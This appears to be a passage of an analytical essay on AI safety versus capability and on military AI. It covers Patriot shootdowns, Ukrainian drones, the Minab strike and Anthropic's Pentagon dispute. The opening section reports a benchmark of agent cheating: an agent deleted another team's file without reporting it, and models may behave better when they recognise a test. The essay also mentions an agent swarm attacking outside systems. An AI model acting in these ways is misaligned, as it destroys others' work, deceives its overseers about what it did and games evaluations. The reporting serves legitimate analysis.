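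If safety cost a lot of capability, one would expect the strongest models to be among the worst behaved. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, several times each. These are five of the results:

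| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. They also make the strongest public models, along with Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder. There is no sign that companies at the top of the market have to accept cheating to make their models more capable.

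The results are much weaker evidence of which companies are careful. Google made both the third and the last model in the table, and a difference in corporate caution cannot explain why one cheats nearly eight times as often as the other. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line. A weaker model may cheat more because it more often fails to finish the task honestly, in which case good behaviour is partly a by-product of capability. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would at work. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops companies from training on them directly but does not stop models from recognising a test.

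A low score also doesn't show how a company makes decisions. OpenAI has the best result in the table, yet a swarm of its agents carried out the attack on outside computer systems that alarmed Amodei earlier in the year. Gray Swan tests finished models, so its scores don't measure whether a company would delay a release, watch its agents properly or tell regulators about a failure, which are the kinds of decisions that ruined Cruise.

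The larger difficulty is that there are so few companies. Suppose two of the five companies at the front are careful. If care made no difference, a careful company would still lead 40% of the time. Hindsight can also change which companies count as careful. OpenAI looks reckless to someone who remembers ChatGPT but cautious to someone who remembers GPT-4. And the comparison leaves out any careful start-up that ran out of money before it had a product. Anthropic might have been one of them without billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

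The ranking also changes quickly. OpenAI's share of the businesses on Ramp peaked in December 2025, and four months later the company had lost first place. In October 2026 those businesses increased their spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1% and on Anthropic's by 0.5%.

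## Has speed paid off in military AI so far?

In 2026 Anthropic gained business customers but lost one of the world's biggest buyers of technology, the US military, which wanted AI quickly and with fewer conditions. Armed forces publish little about how their systems perform, so it is harder to judge whether haste has helped the military than to measure a company's market share. The best-documented failures come from an older generation of automated weapons.

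### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step, so the army used automatic mode against them when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board's official inquiry (2005) called the result a substantial success. Patriots fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

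Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March one battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and killed both crew members. About ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane, but nobody was hurt.

The board found three main causes. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The batteries had poor links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. And the army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but over Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

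Two of the 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. The Patriots hit only about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 allied flights, but pilots still had good reason to fear them.

John Hawley, a psychologist who led the army's review of the crews, explains the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When interference produced a false missile on the radar, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and one fired at once. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead.

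Hawley had described these dangers in a 1992 paper. The army, pleased with the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, instead reduced its crews' training and experience. This was reckless by the definition used here, although the army had 11 years to act and was not in a hurry.

The failures made the Patriot much less useful to the army. After the second shootdown, the air force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is coming, so in Hawley's view the order took the Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles for it to stop. Better training and identification equipment would have let the army keep using the Patriot's speed.

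### Superiority, security and software

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that being ahead of other countries in military technology does not make a country secure. A force that quickly adopts complex, poorly understood systems can lose control of them through accidents, sabotage or unexpected interactions. Its rivals then copy the systems and have accidents too, which may spread across borders. Danzig thought that having a person approve each decision offered little protection, since that person depends on information from the machine and often has very little time.

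The NotPetya attack of 2017 fits Danzig's argument. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and cost about $10 billion by a US government estimate. But Danzig's argument concerns total risk, and a country could accept the whole argument and still conclude that being second would be worse.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames such accidents on the "waterfall" method that most military contractors use to develop software. Officials fix the requirements, engineers design and build the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing it is difficult and expensive. In 1991 a Patriot air-defense system, whose software lost precision when its computer ran for a long time, failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already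 written a correction but did not treat the fault as urgent because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

In a similar case, the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in 2017 after its crew became confused about which station was steering, and ten sailors died. The ship's modernised navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the people who modernised it had not consulted the navy's own experts on how people use machines. When the navy later asked its crews, they overwhelmingly wanted mechanical controls back.

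Ding also gives a contrasting case, in which fast software development worked. In August 2021 the US Air Force used a scheduling tool from its own software team, Kessel Run, to plan the evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the team took less than 12 hours to talk to users, test fixes on a separate copy and install them. The programme that Kessel Run replaced began in 2006 and a decade later had still barely involved its users.

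Quick development can therefore be more careful than slow development. But Kessel Run is a single case, and its product was a timetable, whose faults show up within minutes and rarely kill anyone. The case supports Hegseth's wish for rapid updates better than his wish to remove tests, because the team tested its changes before installing them.

### Drones in Ukraine

The best evidence for speed comes from Ukraine. Pilots steer most of its small attack drones by radio and video, and Russia keeps finding new ways to jam the signal. Ukrainian manufacturers change frequencies and software every few weeks, and larger parts of the design every few months, often after a message from a crew at the front. They built about two million drones in 2024, according to Ukraine's own figures.

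Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine was short of soldiers and artillery shells, so without drones it would almost certainly have lost more ground. Explosive drone boats also helped Ukraine, which had hardly any warships, drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

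Watling and Reynolds found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets, and that most of those that hit armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Jamming and pilot error caused many of the failures, so hurried manufacture does not explain them all. Ukraine can afford this failure rate because the drones are cheap. If a drone costs $500 and 30% arrive, each arrival costs about $1,700, a tiny fraction of the price of an anti-tank missile. A failed drone also seldom hurts its pilot, and its makers can correct the fault in the next batch.

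Software can raise the rate at which drones hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves after losing the signal hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled drones. At the midpoints of those ranges, one hit takes between one and two drones on average, instead of six or seven.

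Some Ukrainian developers have been much more cautious about letting software choose the target. A developer at the drone company Aero Center told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that mistaken strikes are a familiar danger of semi-autonomous weapons. He said automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company also considers the risk to civilians too high.

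Weapons that developers could not change quickly did badly in Ukraine. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of the Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite, fell from about 70% to 6% within weeks as Russia learned to jam it. Early American drones were also expensive and easy to jam. More testing before delivery would not have helped, because a weapon that takes years to update will lose to an enemy that adapts within weeks.

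But Russia adapts quickly too. It was the first to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which makes them impossible to jam. These drones helped Russia cut Ukrainian supply routes in Kursk in early 2025. Speed has kept Ukraine in the war but has not brought it victory. Ukraine has also taken its time on occasion, spending about 18 months preparing the June 2025 raid in which drones hidden in lorries attacked bombers deep inside Russia.

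### American boats and drones

The Pentagon has tried to match this pace, with less success. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

The navy's drone boats had embarrassing trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had stalled one boat off California, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. In November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, a defence start-up, had stopped in the water during another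 test. Sailors warned afterwards that the fault could lead to deaths. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using one of Anduril's attack drones because it kept crashing and missing its targets.

Anduril replied that rapid development involves frequent failures, which is reasonable. Tests are meant to uncover faults, and these failures did little harm. They count against haste only because the navy had ordered many of the boats before their software was reliable. The boats also had to work together, which makes a fault harder to trace than in a single Ukrainian drone with one pilot.

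The most visible result since the January 2026 strategy has been the number of people using AI. The military's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, which started the month before, had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Nextgov. That figure measures access, not whether officers make better decisions. The Pentagon fielded LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on an Iranian design, faster than most American weapons. It displayed the drone in July 2025, had a squadron in the Middle East by December and announced the first use in combat in February, but did not announce how many of the drones reached their targets.

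### Mistakes in choosing targets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officials said they used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence, to pick priority targets and suggest weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

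That day missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported that 157 people died, most of them children. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that at least one American missile had struck the school. It also reported that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Four months later, the government still had not accepted blame or published its inquiry.

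AI's role in the strike is still disputed. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's databases were not connected. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that officials involved in the unpublished inquiry blamed old intelligence and satellite images, cuts to the office that protects civilians, and too much reliance on AI. If the officials are right about the cuts, the Pentagon weakened a proven safeguard while relying more on a new system, much as Kuo's theory would predict.

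Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who say the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab was a fixed site it had already identified. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be right, because an officer can approve a target that software recommended from an old list. The best-supported finding is that nobody checked the old information properly.

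Such a check need not have slowed the attack. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If an analyst needed an hour to review each of 1,000 fixed targets, six analysts could have finished in about a month, before the war began. AI might have done some of the work. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

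People also make deadly mistakes without AI. Lawfare cites the American strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A fair comparison would need the number of mistakes per strike with and without AI, which the military has not published. The closest available data are Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather. Newer models are probably better, but the Pentagon knew from these figures in 2024 that Maven's output needed checking.

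Two other cases are less certain. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced an early version of Maven there. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017 and carried out many more of them, so AI may not have caused the rise. But the rise makes it hard to argue that Maven reduced the harm.

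In Gaza, the evidence comes mostly from anonymous officers. In 2024 six of them told the Israeli magazine *+972* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were wrong, which would mean about 3,700 mistaken names. They also said officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each choice. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts.

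### What Anthropic paid for its limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that such surveillance violated basic rights.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

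Anthropic's limits were narrower than they appeared in the public argument. The company had forbidden weapons that act without a person, but not software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Two days after the refusal, Claude was suggesting targets in Iran. Anthropic's caution therefore did nothing to prevent a mistake like the one at Minab.

Hegseth used two different laws against the company, and two courts have ruled on them:

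| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District judge Rita Lin | Appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |
| Reasoning | The government retaliated against Anthropic's opinions and had no real basis for fearing sabotage | The department could reasonably see Claude's restrictions as a security risk |

Lin also blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth's order was probably the greatest danger to the company, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are both military contractors.

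The appeals court took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model would shut down during an operation. The concern is fair, because a safeguard that fails at the wrong moment can kill soldiers. But it gives the Pentagon reason to test a model and keep a substitute ready, as well as to avoid one supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

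Refusing cost Anthropic business. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the contract was worth. It had a reason to give a high figure while it was suing, but it also told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

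Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the refusal. The company then had a record month on Ramp, but Claude Code was spreading at the same time, so it is impossible to say whether the dispute won enough customers to make up for those it lost. The loss did not stop Anthropic from growing or going public, though a start-up that sold mainly to the military would probably not have survived the same treatment. Anthropic lost this contract because of its caution. The buyer objected to the limits, and Claude had not fallen behind.

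The Pentagon also suffered, because it had to replace a model it was using in a war and gave up one of the strongest models available. OpenAI said that its own agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If those terms hold, the Pentagon went to a lot of trouble to switch suppliers and is still bound by a supplier's limits.

### A war nobody has fought

Secrecy hides both failures and successes, so the public record consists largely of announcements, leaks and disasters too big to conceal. The full Patriot inquiry is classified, with only a short summary released, and the inquiry into Minab was still unpublished in late October. Armies also have reason to keep a successful system secret, because an enemy who knows how it works can prepare for it.

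The wars so far have also been a poor test of whether speed pays, because no two countries with leading AI have fought each other. Iran could not attack American software on anything like the scale that China could, and the United States might have hit the same targets with slower planning. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but their drones mostly run small programs on cheap chips and do not depend on the most advanced models.

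In such a war each side would use decoys, jamming and false data to make the other's models fail. A force with faster updates would recover sooner, as Ukraine's drone makers do. But when a Ukrainian drone fails, the army loses only that drone, whereas thousands of copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. An enemy who found a weakness could exploit it everywhere on the same day, before anyone had time to write an update.
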